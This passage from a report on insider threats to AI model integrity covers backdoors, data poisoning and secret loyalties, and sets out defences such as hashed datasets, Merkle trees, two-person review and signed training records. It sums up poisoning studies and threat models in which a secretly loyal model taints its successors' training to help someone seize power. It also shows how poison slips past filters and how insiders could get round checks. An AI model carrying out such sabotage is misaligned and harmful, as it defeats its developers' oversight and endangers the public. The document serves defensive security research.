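None of these cases is a confirmed backdoor planted by an insider in a frontier model's weights. Banerjee and Aarne argue that attacks on the integrity of AI models are already happening, but their example involves an outsider. They report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that this let users get around the model's safeguards. In his earlier essay, Banerjee described a similar effect in Grok 4, where Pliny's name had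 become a trigger. He considered this an accident, caused by training on X posts full of Pliny's jailbreaks.

The lack of a confirmed insider case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Few insiders may have tried, or some may have succeeded without anyone noticing, and the public record doesn't show which. Banerjee makes a similar point about sabotage between states, where nobody hears about the most successful operations and victims have little wish to publicise them.

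### Who might try, and how likely it is

Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks "moderately likely". They give no probability or time period, so the rating is mainly useful for comparison. They consider states the most likely attackers and rate terrorist groups moderately likely to try, though with cruder methods. They think criminals who want money have better options, such as ransomware or stealing the weights.

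An insider may act out of ideology or personal grievance, or because a foreign intelligence service has recruited them. If a foreign state recruited a researcher at Pellworth, the resulting attack would count as both a state attack and an insider attack. A company that treats insiders as a minor threat separate from states would therefore underestimate how much of the danger comes through its own staff.

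The threat of prosecution should deter some people. American law on economic espionage clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether that act covers an employee who subverts a model through access the company gave them.

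Banerjee and Aarne focus particularly on executives. A sudden leap in AI capability could tempt or pressure a company's leaders to make a powerful system secretly loyal to them, which they could then use to shape public policy and debate. Banerjee and Aarne cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents for unaccountable power at the top of a company. Those cases show that executives can sustain a deception inside a large organisation, but they are weak evidence of how often one would try to subvert a model. Junior researchers and engineers pose another problem because they work directly with the data and weights and attract less attention than executives do.

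How much harm an insider could do depends heavily on what the model can do. Forethought thinks data poisoning becomes potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research and development. By the time AI systems had almost fully automated that work, they would be building their own successors. A model secretly loyal to one person could tamper with the next model's training to give it the same loyalty. Eventually all of the company's most advanced systems might serve that person and could help them seize power.

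Forethought describes two other versions, both triggered by a password. In one, the password activates a secret loyalty. After release, an insider puts the password into the company's code or a system prompt, and copies of the model that encounter it pass it on to other copies. In the other, the password removes the model's safeguards, and the insider uses the now fully obedient model to help plant a loyalty in later systems. Forethought finds this version much less worrying than the others but possibly much harder to defend against.

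These scenarios are conjecture about systems more capable than those Forethought knew. If they are roughly right, an ambitious attacker has a reason to wait, because planting a loyalty too early would risk discovery for little gain. Years without a serious incident would therefore not show that a company's staff posed no threat.

### Reasons for doubt

In the fictional 2028 attack that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, a backdoor activates whenever the model sees signs of American software. Banerjee thinks it quite plausible that someone testing the model before release would have found such a common trigger. An obscure trigger is easier to hide, but an attacker who uses one can affect only the few pieces of software that contain it.

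This trade-off makes it harder to attack a whole economy but does less to protect a single target. Banerjee notes that a state could insert an obscure trigger into systems it has already broken into. The employee who targeted the dairy would not need to insert one, because the dairy already puts its own name at the top of its files.

Banerjee thinks secret loyalties that need no trigger would be very dangerous if developers could reliably train a chosen disposition into a model and if its presence were hard to prove. He finds both assumptions plausible but is fairly uncertain about them. Forethought thinks black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of early 2026. That seems too optimistic for narrow loyalties, since some have already passed such audits. Testers would have many more chances to notice a broad one.

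Motive is a further reason for doubt. An angry employee can do damage faster by breaking something, which is roughly what ByteDance accused its intern of doing. Planting a subtle backdoor and leaving it alone for months makes more sense for a foreign recruit, a committed ideologue or someone who expects to profit from controlling the model later. Such people are probably rare, but Pellworth would have to worry about other insiders too. One person acting alone there can change a system prompt or replace a checkpoint, and an impulsive or overconfident employee could change the prompt with almost no preparation, as the February incident at xAI showed.

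## Securing training data and the filters that screen it

At Pellworth, one employee acting alone can alter the raw data, the filters or the fine-tuning examples. Pellworth has to prevent this and record every change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend most of the following steps, and their order matters.

1. Record the source of every item when it arrives. For a web page, that means a stable address and the time of collection. For other items, it means the person, supplier or model that produced them.
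2. Restrict who may edit the collection. Most people who work with the data only need to read it.
3. Require a second person to approve each change, and have the storage system enforce the rule.
4. Log every transformation, such as filtering or removing duplicates, along with the version of the program and the person who ran it.
5. Freeze the final set in write-once storage, where people can read a file but cannot alter or delete it.
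6. Hash the frozen set, and keep the hash where the people who manage the data cannot change it.
7. Check the hash when training reads the data, and stop the run if it does not match.

If Pellworth had worked this way, the employee who targeted the dairy could still have written bad examples, because writing examples was her job. But she would have needed a colleague to approve them under her name, and she could not have deleted them afterwards. These steps make poisoning riskier for the insider, but a reviewer may still miss it. The colleague might well have overlooked one missing check in a long piece of code.

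The record should also cover how training uses the data. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed records of training that include the sampling policy, which determines how often training draws on each part of a dataset. Without a record of that policy, an insider could leave every document unchanged but have the run repeat a few of them many times. RAND also advises developers to check their test datasets for tampering. An insider who can edit the tests could remove the ones most likely to expose a backdoor.

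Forethought argues for tracking all the data that goes into a model in a tamper-proof way, mainly so that nobody can insert data without the company knowing. It expects that companies will more likely than not do this by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because very capable AI could speed up the engineering. But it notes that they may have to start building the infrastructure well before then, which is hard to justify to a team with a release deadline. Banerjee and Aarne are less hopeful about adoption, warning that companies avoid many of these measures because they slow people down.

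### One hash for a whole collection

A single hash of the entire collection would reveal any change, but the training program would have to read every document to check one. A tree of hashes, or Merkle tree, avoids this. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing training data, uses a Merkle tree to commit a developer to an exact dataset without revealing the documents.

Take a collection of eight documents. The program hashes each of them, which gives h₁ to h₈. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

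h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

Here H is the hash procedure and ‖ means writing one string after the other. The eight hashes become four, then two, then one, called the root. Changing a single word in document 3 changes h₃ and every hash computed from it, including the root, so this one short string commits the company to all eight documents.

To check document 3, the training program hashes it and combines the result with h₄, then with h₁₂, then with the joint hash of documents 5 to 8. If the final hash equals the root, the document belongs to the approved set and nobody has altered it. The program needs three extra hashes for eight documents. Each doubling of the collection adds one more, so a billion documents require about 30.

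*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of poisoned audio data, builds a hash tree in which each bottom entry covers a recording's file, identifier and label, so an attacker who changes only a label still changes the root. A language-model developer could include each document's source in the same way, so that an insider could not later change the recorded source without changing the root.

In that design, the training program verifies the root before it loads any data and aborts if there is a mismatch. The developer can also publish the root in an append-only log, so that an insider who replaced the dataset could not also replace the old root. If the program checks only at the start, someone could still swap a file before training reads it. Checking each document as it is read prevents this, provided that nobody has tampered with the training code that performs the check.

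### How few documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the absolute number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a sizeable share, which would make these precautions less important.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 documents,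 but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. A reviewer reading documents at random would almost certainly never see one.

The result also held in fine-tuning, the stage at which the dairy's backdoor was planted. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the backdoor. A company therefore can't count on a large amount of clean data to prevent one.

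Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and 13 billion weights is small for a leading model. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as writing backdoored code. Earlier work had found complex behaviour harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* likewise cautions that the result does not prove 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data in a sophisticated way. The dairy's backdoor might need many more than 250 examples. It might also need fewer, because the employee can test her work and the models in the study learned from random text. No experiment here settles the number, so 250 is a poor safety threshold.

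Souly and colleagues also left open whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic post-training. When they continued pre-training one model on clean data, its backdoor slowly weakened. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors planted in pre-training survived clean post-training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, but the poison made up 0.1% of the data, a far larger share than in the earlier study. One of the two ways of writing the poison also produced a much weaker backdoor.

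Anthropic thinks the 250-document result helps defenders more than attackers. It argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting any documents into a developer's training set, rather than writing enough of them. An insider who can edit that set doesn't face this difficulty.

### What a filter changes

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document figure to estimate how accurate a filter would have to be. They count in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes, and assume 1,150 tokens per document. The attacker then needs about 287,000 poisoned tokens to reach the model. If the filter catches a share c of the poison, the attacker has to submit

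287,000 ÷ (1 − c)

tokens. A filter that catches 99.9% lets through one token in a thousand, so the attacker needs 287 million, or roughly 250,000 documents. That sounds like a lot, but Banerjee and Aarne compare it with a training set of 100 trillion tokens, of which it is only 0.00029%. With a filter that catches 99%, the attacker needs about 29 million tokens.

The calculation assumes a training set for a model with 5 trillion weights, similar to public estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 20 tokens of data per weight. It also assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any Souly and colleagues tested, and that the filter catches every kind of poison equally well. The length of the documents matters less. Souly and colleagues put the average at 1,680 tokens, which would raise the amount the attacker needs to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the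 set.

The most generous assumption is that the filter never discards good data by mistake. If it wrongly removed 1% of a 100-trillion-token collection, the developer would lose a trillion tokens. Banerjee and Aarne expect such losses to make the resulting model less capable even when the filter is fairly good. A company will therefore feel pressure to loosen its filter, and an insider who proposes doing so can cite the lost capability as a legitimate reason.

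If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an outsider who needs 250 to get through must write and place about 250,000. Even if that is a tiny percentage of the training data, it is a thousand times as many documents to produce, and a campaign that large is easier to notice. But an insider who can add data after the filter has run still needs only 250, so improving the filter from 99% to 99.9% does not make that insider's task any harder.

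Pellworth should therefore freeze and hash the data as soon as filtering ends. Anything a researcher wants to add later should go through the same filter and approval, and the enlarged set should get a new root hash. Freezing the raw data before filtering would also help, because a second team could then rerun the approved filter on it and confirm that the output exactly matches the set that training will use.

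### Data from suppliers

When Pellworth buys fine-tuning examples, the first steps in this procedure happen at another company. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who often supply such data, though the feasibility of this is less studied than that of poisoning the public web. Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to treat purchased data with extra suspicion. They would like suppliers to provide auditable records of everyone who handled the data, or cryptographic guarantees of its origin, but say methods for this need more research.

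In the meantime, Pellworth can ask the supplier to hash and sign each delivery, which protects the data in transit but not from the supplier's own employees. To guard against those employees, Pellworth could require the supplier to record who wrote each example and have a second worker review it. Pellworth should also keep each supplier's data identifiable after mixing it with the rest. If a supplier later reports a dishonest employee, Pellworth will need to know which models were trained on that person's work.

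### Data from other models

Synthetic data can pass on a model's behaviour even when nobody can see that behaviour in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model.

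Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, used a similar method to pass on a backdoor instead of a harmless liking for owls. Their teacher answered in French if a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The student trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. It then answered 23.5% of prompts with women's names in French, and none of those with men's names. In this version, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

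Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In that paper's tests, the effect disappeared when all the weights were fine-tuned, and it usually faded if the system prompt differed between training and use. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the effect in a small model after fine-tuning all the weights.

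They also disagree about whether the two models have to be related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between two unrelated model families, in either direction. Tang and colleagues found some transfer, though much weaker, between small models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or architecture. With identical models, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, compared with 14% when the architectures differed.

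Banerjee and Aarne wrote before these results and assumed that transfer requires the models to share a base, so they advised special care with data generated by the model being trained. Forethought also singles out data generated midway through training, because an attacker with access to the half-trained model might use it to craft poisoned data that looks innocent. Both precautions still make sense, since transfer is strongest between closely related models. But the results from Tang and colleagues are a good reason to record which model generated each synthetic item, even if the model came from another company.

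Reading the data is a poor substitute for that record. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. Between 40% and 92% of the transfer remained in one family of models, but at most 36% in another. When the transfer depends on frequencies, no single sequence looks suspicious, so a filter that judges items one at a time has little to detect. If Pellworth discovers a backdoor in a model it used as a teacher, it can at least use the record to identify which datasets, and therefore which later models, may have inherited it.

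Some post-training methods have no finished dataset to freeze. In on-policy distillation, the student model generates text during training and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to it. A record that lists only the source of the text would therefore omit the teacher. Pellworth would have to record the teacher's hash along with the prompts and the generated text.

### Protecting the filters

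An insider could weaken a filter or poison the examples it learns from, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend that a second person approve every filter update and that a tamper-proof log record it. The same rule should cover the filter's training examples and its threshold, the score above which it rejects a document. A small change to the threshold may look like routine tuning but let through ten times as much poisoned data.

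They also recommend planting known-bad test items, sometimes called canaries, that a working filter should catch. If these get through, someone may have tampered with the filter. The people who maintain the filter should not know what the items are, because an insider who knew could weaken the filter but make sure it still caught them. The company has to remove every test item before training, whether or not the filter caught it, or the test would itself poison the model. A separate list of the items' hashes makes this easy.

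A test with only a handful of items will usually miss a subtle change. Suppose an insider weakens a filter so that it catches 99% of poisoned data instead of 99.9%. If the company tests it with 20 poisoned items, the filter will still catch all of them about four times out of five. With 1,000 items, the company can expect about ten to get through instead of one, which is hard to overlook. Even a large test covers only the kinds of poison the company thought to include. Some poisoned data passes filters even when the defender knows what to look for.

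Companies also have to decide how many employees should know how the filters work. Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting the work among teams so that no insider understands the whole pipeline. One team might handle spam, for example, while another looks for hidden messages. Forethought suggests limiting details of the filters to a small group if research shows that attackers gain a lot by practising against them. But Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that teams that cannot share knowledge may build worse filters, and that the few people who still understand the whole pipeline gain more power over it.

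Splitting knowledge can also make it harder to review changes properly, because a reviewer who isn't allowed to know how a filter works can't judge an update to it. Each part of the pipeline needs at least two people who understand it fully, which may be difficult for a company of Pellworth's size. Pellworth should probably let its data engineers read one another's filter code, while keeping only the test items and exact thresholds secret. It should first make sure that nobody can add data after filtering, since an insider who can do that can bypass the filters without understanding them.

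### Signs that something has gone wrong

A hash mismatch should stop the training run, even though a failing disk or an interrupted copy can cause one as well as an attack. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping copies of the data in several places, and Pellworth can compare the damaged set with one of these. An engineer can find the altered document in about 30 steps, even among a billion, by starting at the root and following the hashes that differ. Accidental damage usually leaves unreadable text or a missing piece. A fluent new paragraph or a cleanly removed line of code suggests that a person made the change.

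Unexplained late additions are harder to judge, because researchers often have good reasons to add data shortly before a run. Pellworth can start by checking that the number of items that left the filter, plus the approved additions, equals the number in the frozen set. Any surplus item without a source, an approval or an entry in the filter's log should stay out of training until someone other than the person who added it can explain it.

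RAND also recommends monitoring the training loss, the model's running error, for anomalies. This may reveal crude tampering, but a few hundred poisoned documents among billions would probably barely change the loss.

If more test items than usual get through a filter, the security team should first compare the filter's hash with that of the approved version. A mismatch means someone has swapped or edited the filter. If the hashes match, the fault may lie in an approved update or in the examples the filter learned from, and the team must review both. Either way, Pellworth can no longer trust any dataset the filter has screened since it last passed the test, and should screen the raw data again with a version known to work.

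## Securing code, training runs and model weights

Once Pellworth has frozen and hashed the data for its next coding model, nobody can change that data unnoticed. An insider could still alter the training code, the settings of the run, or the resulting weights. Pellworth therefore needs to check each stage's output before the next stage uses it. Software has to enforce these checks, since a written rule won't stop someone who intends to break it.

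| Handover | The system goes ahead only if |
|---|---|
| Code enters the shared repository | A second person has approved the final version |
| Code becomes a runnable program | A protected build system made the program from the approved code |
| The program starts a training run | The data, code and settings all match approved hashes |
| One training stage passes weights to the next | The checkpoint matches the signed record of the stage that produced it |
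| A finished checkpoint goes to release | Its records are complete and two people have approved it |
| Released weights go into service | The weights on the serving machines match the released hash |

Software companies have years of practice at checking code and the programs built from it. The methods for checking training runs and model weights are newer and less complete.

### Only reviewed code may run

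Google checks its own software with a system called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). Borg runs that software across Google's data centres and launches more than 4 billion containers, or packaged programs, a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google introduced BAB to defend against insiders. People in a team know and trust one another, but the risk that someone will tamper with code or data rises as a company grows.

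Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the process as of May 2024. An engineer writes a change, and at least one other engineer approves it. A build system, isolated from the employees who use it, turns the approved code into a program and signs a provenance record listing the source code, outside components, build settings and the program's hash. When someone asks Borg to run the program, Borg first checks with Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) that the code and configuration meet the policy for that service. If they don't, the program does not start, even if the employee normally has permission to deploy it. Settings typed at the command line and changes to the policy need the same review as code.

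In 2021 Google turned these ideas into a public framework called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), and soon gave it to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. SLSA's Build track has three levels. Level 1 requires a record of how the program was built, but this record is trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build platform signs the record, which prevents tampering after the build. Forging the record may still be easy, but this level is meant to deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. Level 3 is meant to stop insiders from tampering during the build. The platform must prevent builds from influencing one another and keep its signing key out of reach of build steps that users define.

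SLSA (2025) added a *Source* track for code in version 1.2, released that November. At the track's top level, two trusted people must agree to every change, including edits made during review.

A company needs to protect both its source code and its build process. SLSA gives the example of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, where a contractor with access to the code added a change that redirected funds to themself. A second reviewer could have caught it. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, intruders compromised the build platform so that it inserted malicious behaviour into each build, which a review of the source code would not have revealed.

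Outside code is a weak point. Google says changes that outside developers make to code it imports often don't go through the same review controls as changes to its own code. A training program relies on large outside libraries such as PyTorch, which in turn rely on others, and the program's SLSA level does not cover them. Pellworth should list the exact version and hash of every library and have the build system reject anything else. The list should include even a charting library if the training program loads it, because any code running inside that program may be able to change the weights in memory.

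### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Two-person review works only if people can read code as fast as their colleagues produce it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Banerjee and Aarne cite a report by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, that AI had written all of his contributions in December 2025. Both figures are self-reported, and neither shows how closely anyone read the code.

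Suppose each engineer at Pellworth used to review three changes a week and spent half an hour on each. If AI tools raise the number to 15 and the engineers review them in the same total time, each change gets six minutes. Authors may also understand their own changes less well, because they may only skim an agent's work, whereas they would have thought about every line they wrote by hand.

Counting approvals will not reveal this problem. SLSA says that reviews should cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code, but it has no measure of how well reviewers do so. Pellworth could measure this by occasionally submitting changes with a known fault, such as a data loader that quietly repeats some examples, and counting how many the reviewers catch. The repository would have to block these changes from merging even if the reviewers approved them. If each reviewer misses 40% of the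 faults and their mistakes are unrelated, two reviewers would together miss 16%. The real figure would probably be higher, because a subtle fault is hard for everyone to spot.

AI agents also create a loophole in the two-person rule. An engineer who controls an agent's account could have the agent submit a change and then approve it herself, so the record would show two accounts even though only one person was involved. SLSA describes two common remedies, barring bots from contributing or reviewing code and requiring more human reviews when they do. A company whose models write most of its code can hardly bar them, so Pellworth should require two people to approve any change an agent submits.

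SLSA lets a company exempt a "trusted robot" from review, such as a program that moves code between repositories, if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An agent that writes whatever its user asks for doesn't fit the spirit of that exemption, even if nobody can alter the agent's software.

Pellworth could also use a model to review code, which would relieve its engineers of routine work. But if the reviewing model shares a backdoor with the model that wrote the code, it may approve the changes that review is meant to catch. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. Pellworth could likewise use a reviewing model from another developer, and reserve its engineers' time for the code that handles training data, rewards, checkpoints and security checks.

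### Treating a training run as a build

Chaudhuri and colleagues, who describe Google's approach, treat training as a kind of build. The training code, libraries and datasets are the sources, and the model is the product. A model's provenance record should therefore list all of these sources.

Training is harder to control than an ordinary build, though. Researchers often improvise a series of steps across several systems, and no central configuration records them. Because runs are long and expensive, many training libraries let engineers add data or code to a run already in progress. The specialised chips also make it difficult to isolate a run the way a build system isolates a build. BAB makes an exception for iterative development of machine-learning code, which Google's documentation says does not suit human review before deployment. The documentation says that other controls compensate,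 but does not describe them.

In April 2024 Google was still adopting SLSA for its models. Google's signed record tied each model to the service account that trained it, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. Google planned to check every model against the expected signing key, so that an insider could not overwrite the weights undetected. Chaudhuri and colleagues found SLSA's higher build levels particularly hard to reach for models.

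A company can record what goes into a training run in three ways. The software that loads data and saves checkpoints can log each action, but this misses any job that bypasses that software. The storage system's own logs cover every file that anyone opens, but it is often hard to tell which model an entry relates to. Ideally, each job would declare its inputs and outputs in advance and run in a sandbox, a closed environment that blocks access to anything undeclared. This works only if the company requires it of every team.

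At Pellworth, a researcher would write a settings file with the number of steps, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the sampling policy, and the seed for the program's random numbers. After a colleague approved the file, the researcher would ask a training service to start the run. This service would be an automated account with its own signing key, which no researcher or infrastructure engineer could read. It would fetch the approved code, data and settings, check their hashes and start the job.

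The researcher can watch the run and stop it, but cannot log in to the machines or add anything. If the run becomes unstable and needs a lower learning rate, the service saves a checkpoint, the colleague approves a new settings file, and the run continues under a new record. Waiting for approval at night would irritate researchers, but Pellworth could reduce the delay by approving a range of learning rates in advance.

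### A chain of records

Suppose Pellworth makes its model in three runs. After each run, the training service signs a record of its inputs and outputs. The hashes below have four characters to make them easier to compare.

| | Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset hash | 3f9a | b27c | 61d0 |
| Code version | 88e1 | 88e1 | 9c45 |
| Settings hash | 07bd | e3f2 | 5a18 |
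| Parent checkpoint | None | c4d7 | 2e6b |
| New checkpoint | c4d7 | 2e6b | f105 |

Each run's parent is the checkpoint that the previous run produced. Before release, a program hashes the finished file, which should give f105, and finds the record of the run that produced it. It then follows the parents back to the start of pre-training. At each step it checks the training service's signature and confirms that somebody approved the dataset, code and settings.

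If an infrastructure engineer replaces a checkpoint with a poisoned model before reinforcement learning begins, the file's hash will no longer match the one recorded for that checkpoint. The training service checks the hash when it loads the file and stops the run. If the engineer replaces the final checkpoint instead, the release program detects the mismatch.

**An unlogged extra fine-tune.** A researcher copies the final model to another machine, trains it briefly on 300 examples of her own, and submits the result for release. The release program rejects it because no signed record lists its hash, d8c3, as the new checkpoint. She can write a record herself but can't sign it as the training service. If Pellworth collected records but didn't require them for release, the model would go out and someone would have to notice the missing record later.

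Suppose someone changes the sampling policy so that fine-tuning repeats a few examples 50 times. The settings file now hashes to 91aa, which nobody approved, so the service blocks the run. This check works only if the service hashes the settings that the program actually uses. If it hashed the approved file and then let the engineer override a value at the command line, the record would show the approved settings even though the run used different ones.

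The fine-tuning set b27c contains the bad examples aimed at the dairy. A colleague read them, didn't notice the missing check and approved the set. Every hash matches and every signature is valid, so the model passes verification. The signatures prove where the model came from, but not that it is sound. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) also points out this limit to developers who publish models. If someone later finds the dairy backdoor, investigators can at least use the chain of signatures to find every model trained from checkpoint 2e6b.

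The chain records only the start and end of each run, so an engineer who got into the training machines during a run could change the weights in memory, and the service would still sign the result. Chaudhuri and colleagues list tampering before the record is signed as an open problem, and consider full isolation of training difficult and costly. For now, Pellworth should at least require a second person to approve any login to the machines during a run, and include every such login in the model's history.

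### Why weights in training have no reference hash

A company can check finished weights against a hash, but during training each step changes the weights and therefore the hash. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this leaves no stable reference to check against. Nobody can know the right hash after step 50,000 without running the first 50,000 steps. Pellworth can only record the hash of each saved checkpoint and make sure nobody changes the file afterwards.

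Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend signing every checkpoint when a long job runs on shared machines, so that an attacker can't interrupt the job and make it restart from a corrupted one. But the checkpoints can be so large that signing delays the run, and in 2024 Google's signing library left this option off by default. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the tool hashes each of a model's files separately and lists the hashes in a manifest. If a checkpoint consists of a thousand files, many machines can hash them at the same time, which reduces the delay, and the service then has to sign only the short manifest.

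Saving the weights more often would leave an insider less time between records. Banerjee and Aarne describe an extreme version, in which the developer saves the weights, the training data used and the other details of the calculation at every step. They expect it to create major storage bottlenecks, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose Pellworth's model has 70 billion weights and trains for 100,000 steps. A common arrangement uses 2 bytes per weight for the model itself and another 12 for numbers that the training procedure carries from one step to the next. One full snapshot then takes

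70 billion × 14 bytes = 980 billion bytes,

or nearly a terabyte. Saving one at every step would take 98,000 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost about $2 million a month, and the machines would have to write almost a terabyte every few seconds without slowing the run.

Saving a snapshot every thousand steps would take 98 terabytes and cost about $2,000 a month, which is little compared with the cost of the training. Tampering between snapshots could go unrecorded, but auditors could compare neighbouring snapshots for unusual jumps or rerun a suspicious stretch. Small numerical differences would limit what a rerun could show.

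### Keeping old checkpoints for later audit

Two years after releasing a model, a developer will have better tools for finding backdoors than it had on the day of release. If it has kept its old checkpoints, it can use the new tools on them, including the ancestors of models still in use. Google keeps the source code of its production programs for at least 18 months. Pellworth should keep its checkpoints for as long as it uses any model descended from them, since a backdoor in an old model may persist in its descendants after the old model is retired.

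Old checkpoints also help investigators find when a backdoor entered. Suppose a customer reports that the model writes weaker code for the dairy, and Pellworth has 100 checkpoints in order. Investigators test the middle one. If it shows the behaviour, they search the earlier half, and otherwise the later half, halving the range each time. Seven tests are enough to find the first affected checkpoint if the backdoor stayed in the model once it appeared. The training record then shows which data was used in training just before that checkpoint. If the backdoor developed slowly or is intermittent, investigators would have to test many more checkpoints and compare how strongly each one shows the behaviour.

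If the damage began late, Pellworth may be able to restart from the last clean checkpoint instead of training from scratch, but only if it has kept the full snapshot. Inspection requires only the weights, which take 0.14 terabytes per snapshot, so Pellworth could eventually delete the rest of the older snapshots. It should also keep the software needed to run the saved weights, because engineers will test less if they first have to rebuild a two-year-old set of libraries.

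Keeping old checkpoints helps protect integrity but makes confidentiality harder, because each extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal the model. Pellworth can keep them encrypted in write-once storage away from its everyday systems, and have two people approve each request to read them.

### Release to customers and to staff

Between training and release, developers often shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely, a process called quantisation. This legitimately changes the hash, so the conversion needs its own record with the original checkpoint as parent. Otherwise, an insider could pass off a different file as the quantised version. Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that some common file formats can contain programs that run when someone loads the model. Pellworth should use a format that holds only weights, so that an insider can't attach ordinary malicious code to a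 model whose behaviour is sound.

Safety tests also have to apply to the exact file that Pellworth releases. Chaudhuri and colleagues noted in 2024 that people usually had to trust whoever ran such tests, because nothing protected the results from alteration. They suggested running tests in a protected area of a processor and signing the scores. A signed result that includes the model's hash stops an insider from testing one model and releasing another.

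Banerjee and Aarne recommend multi-party authorisation for release, which means the system prevents anyone from releasing a model alone. They also recommend independent verification that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint, and a log of who approved it, what tests it passed and how it is meant to behave. At Pellworth, the serving system could require two people from different teams to sign the same release document, although two signatories who conspire could still defeat this. The document should include hashes of the system prompt and serving software as well as the model, because the prompt changes at xAI altered what Grok said without changing its weights.

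After release, the serving machines should hash the weights when they load them and again at regular intervals. Banerjee and Aarne say hardware should ideally enforce this, since an insider who controls a machine's software could make it report the right hash while running the wrong model.

Developers that publish their weights can let customers run the same check. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that signs models of any format or size. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has since March 2025 signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue. In the method described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user names the expected signer when checking a model. Pellworth's serving machines should likewise accept only the release service's signature, because many employees can produce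 valid signatures of their own. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the tool, plans to add details such as training data sources and hardware to the signature format. Without such details, a customer who verifies a model learns who signed it but little about how it was made.

A developer may use a new model for months to write code, generate training data or run experiments before releasing it, and some models are never released. A backdoor in such a model could be worse than one in a public product, because the model works on the systems that produce its successors. Checks that apply only at public release would miss it. Pellworth should require the same records and approvals before any model gets access to its code repository or training data. An approach like BAB's could be a practical way to enforce this. At Google, Borg issues the credentials a program needs to identify itself only after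 the BAB check. An unapproved model at Pellworth could still answer questions in a test environment, but it would lack the credentials to change anything.

### Research outside the controlled path

Researchers run many small experiments, most of which fail. If each one needed an approved settings file, researchers would either slow down badly or work around the system. Google lets development jobs run with fewer controls if they have no access to sensitive data, and RAND recommends separating and isolating training environments. Pellworth could give its researchers a separate area where they can train whatever they like, as long as nothing from it enters a product without passing the usual checks.

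When an experiment succeeds, the researcher submits the code, data and settings for approval, and the training service repeats the run. The original checkpoint stays in the research area. Under a similar rule in SLSA, approval of code in one place does not carry over when someone moves it to another. Repeating a fine-tune costs little compared with pre-training, which is too expensive to do twice, so Pellworth should put pre-training runs on the controlled path from the beginning.

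A backdoor could leave the research area through a model's outputs as well as its checkpoints. A researcher might use an experimental model to generate examples for a production run, or to grade another model's answers. The examples could pass on a backdoor, as experiments with subliminal learning suggest, and the grader could reward one. Pellworth should treat both the examples and the grades as products of the experimental model, and ask for that model's training records before using them. If this makes a useful dataset too hard to approve, somebody will press for an exception. The company should decide in advance who can grant exceptions, and have that person sign for each one.

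### Logs, emergencies and where to start

All these records are useless if an administrator can rewrite them. Pellworth can make changes visible by linking the entries in its log with hashes. If mₙ is the text of entry n, the log stores

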